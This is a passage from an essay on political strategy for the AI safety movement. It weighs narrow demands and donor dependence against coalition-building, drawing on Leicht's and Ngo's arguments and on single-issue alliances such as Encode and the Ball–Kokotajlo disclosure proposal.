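A narrow demand has drawbacks too. It leaves the movement dependent on experts and a few rich donors, whose influence is easy to attack. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that money that flows "too narrowly and visibly" provokes opponents. Seventy people who mildly agree can also lose to 30 determined opponents, because legislators hear more from those who care most. Keeping to a narrow demand is also hard for rationalists, who enjoy arguing about everything.

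In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo argues that attempts to control other people usually backfire and that growing AI capabilities will bring more worried people into the coalition anyway. This case for patience suits someone who expects gradual progress, but someone who expects a sudden leap, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, may think most of those people will arrive too late.

Leicht prefers a middle course in which separate organisations each represent one group on one issue. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse material. Artists could campaign on copyright and unions on jobs, and each could support a safety bill without adopting the others' causes. Ball and Kokotajlo's joint proposal on disclosure was one such alliance. These alliances avoid bundling causes, but they are temporary because an ally on one bill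 has no obligation to support the next.
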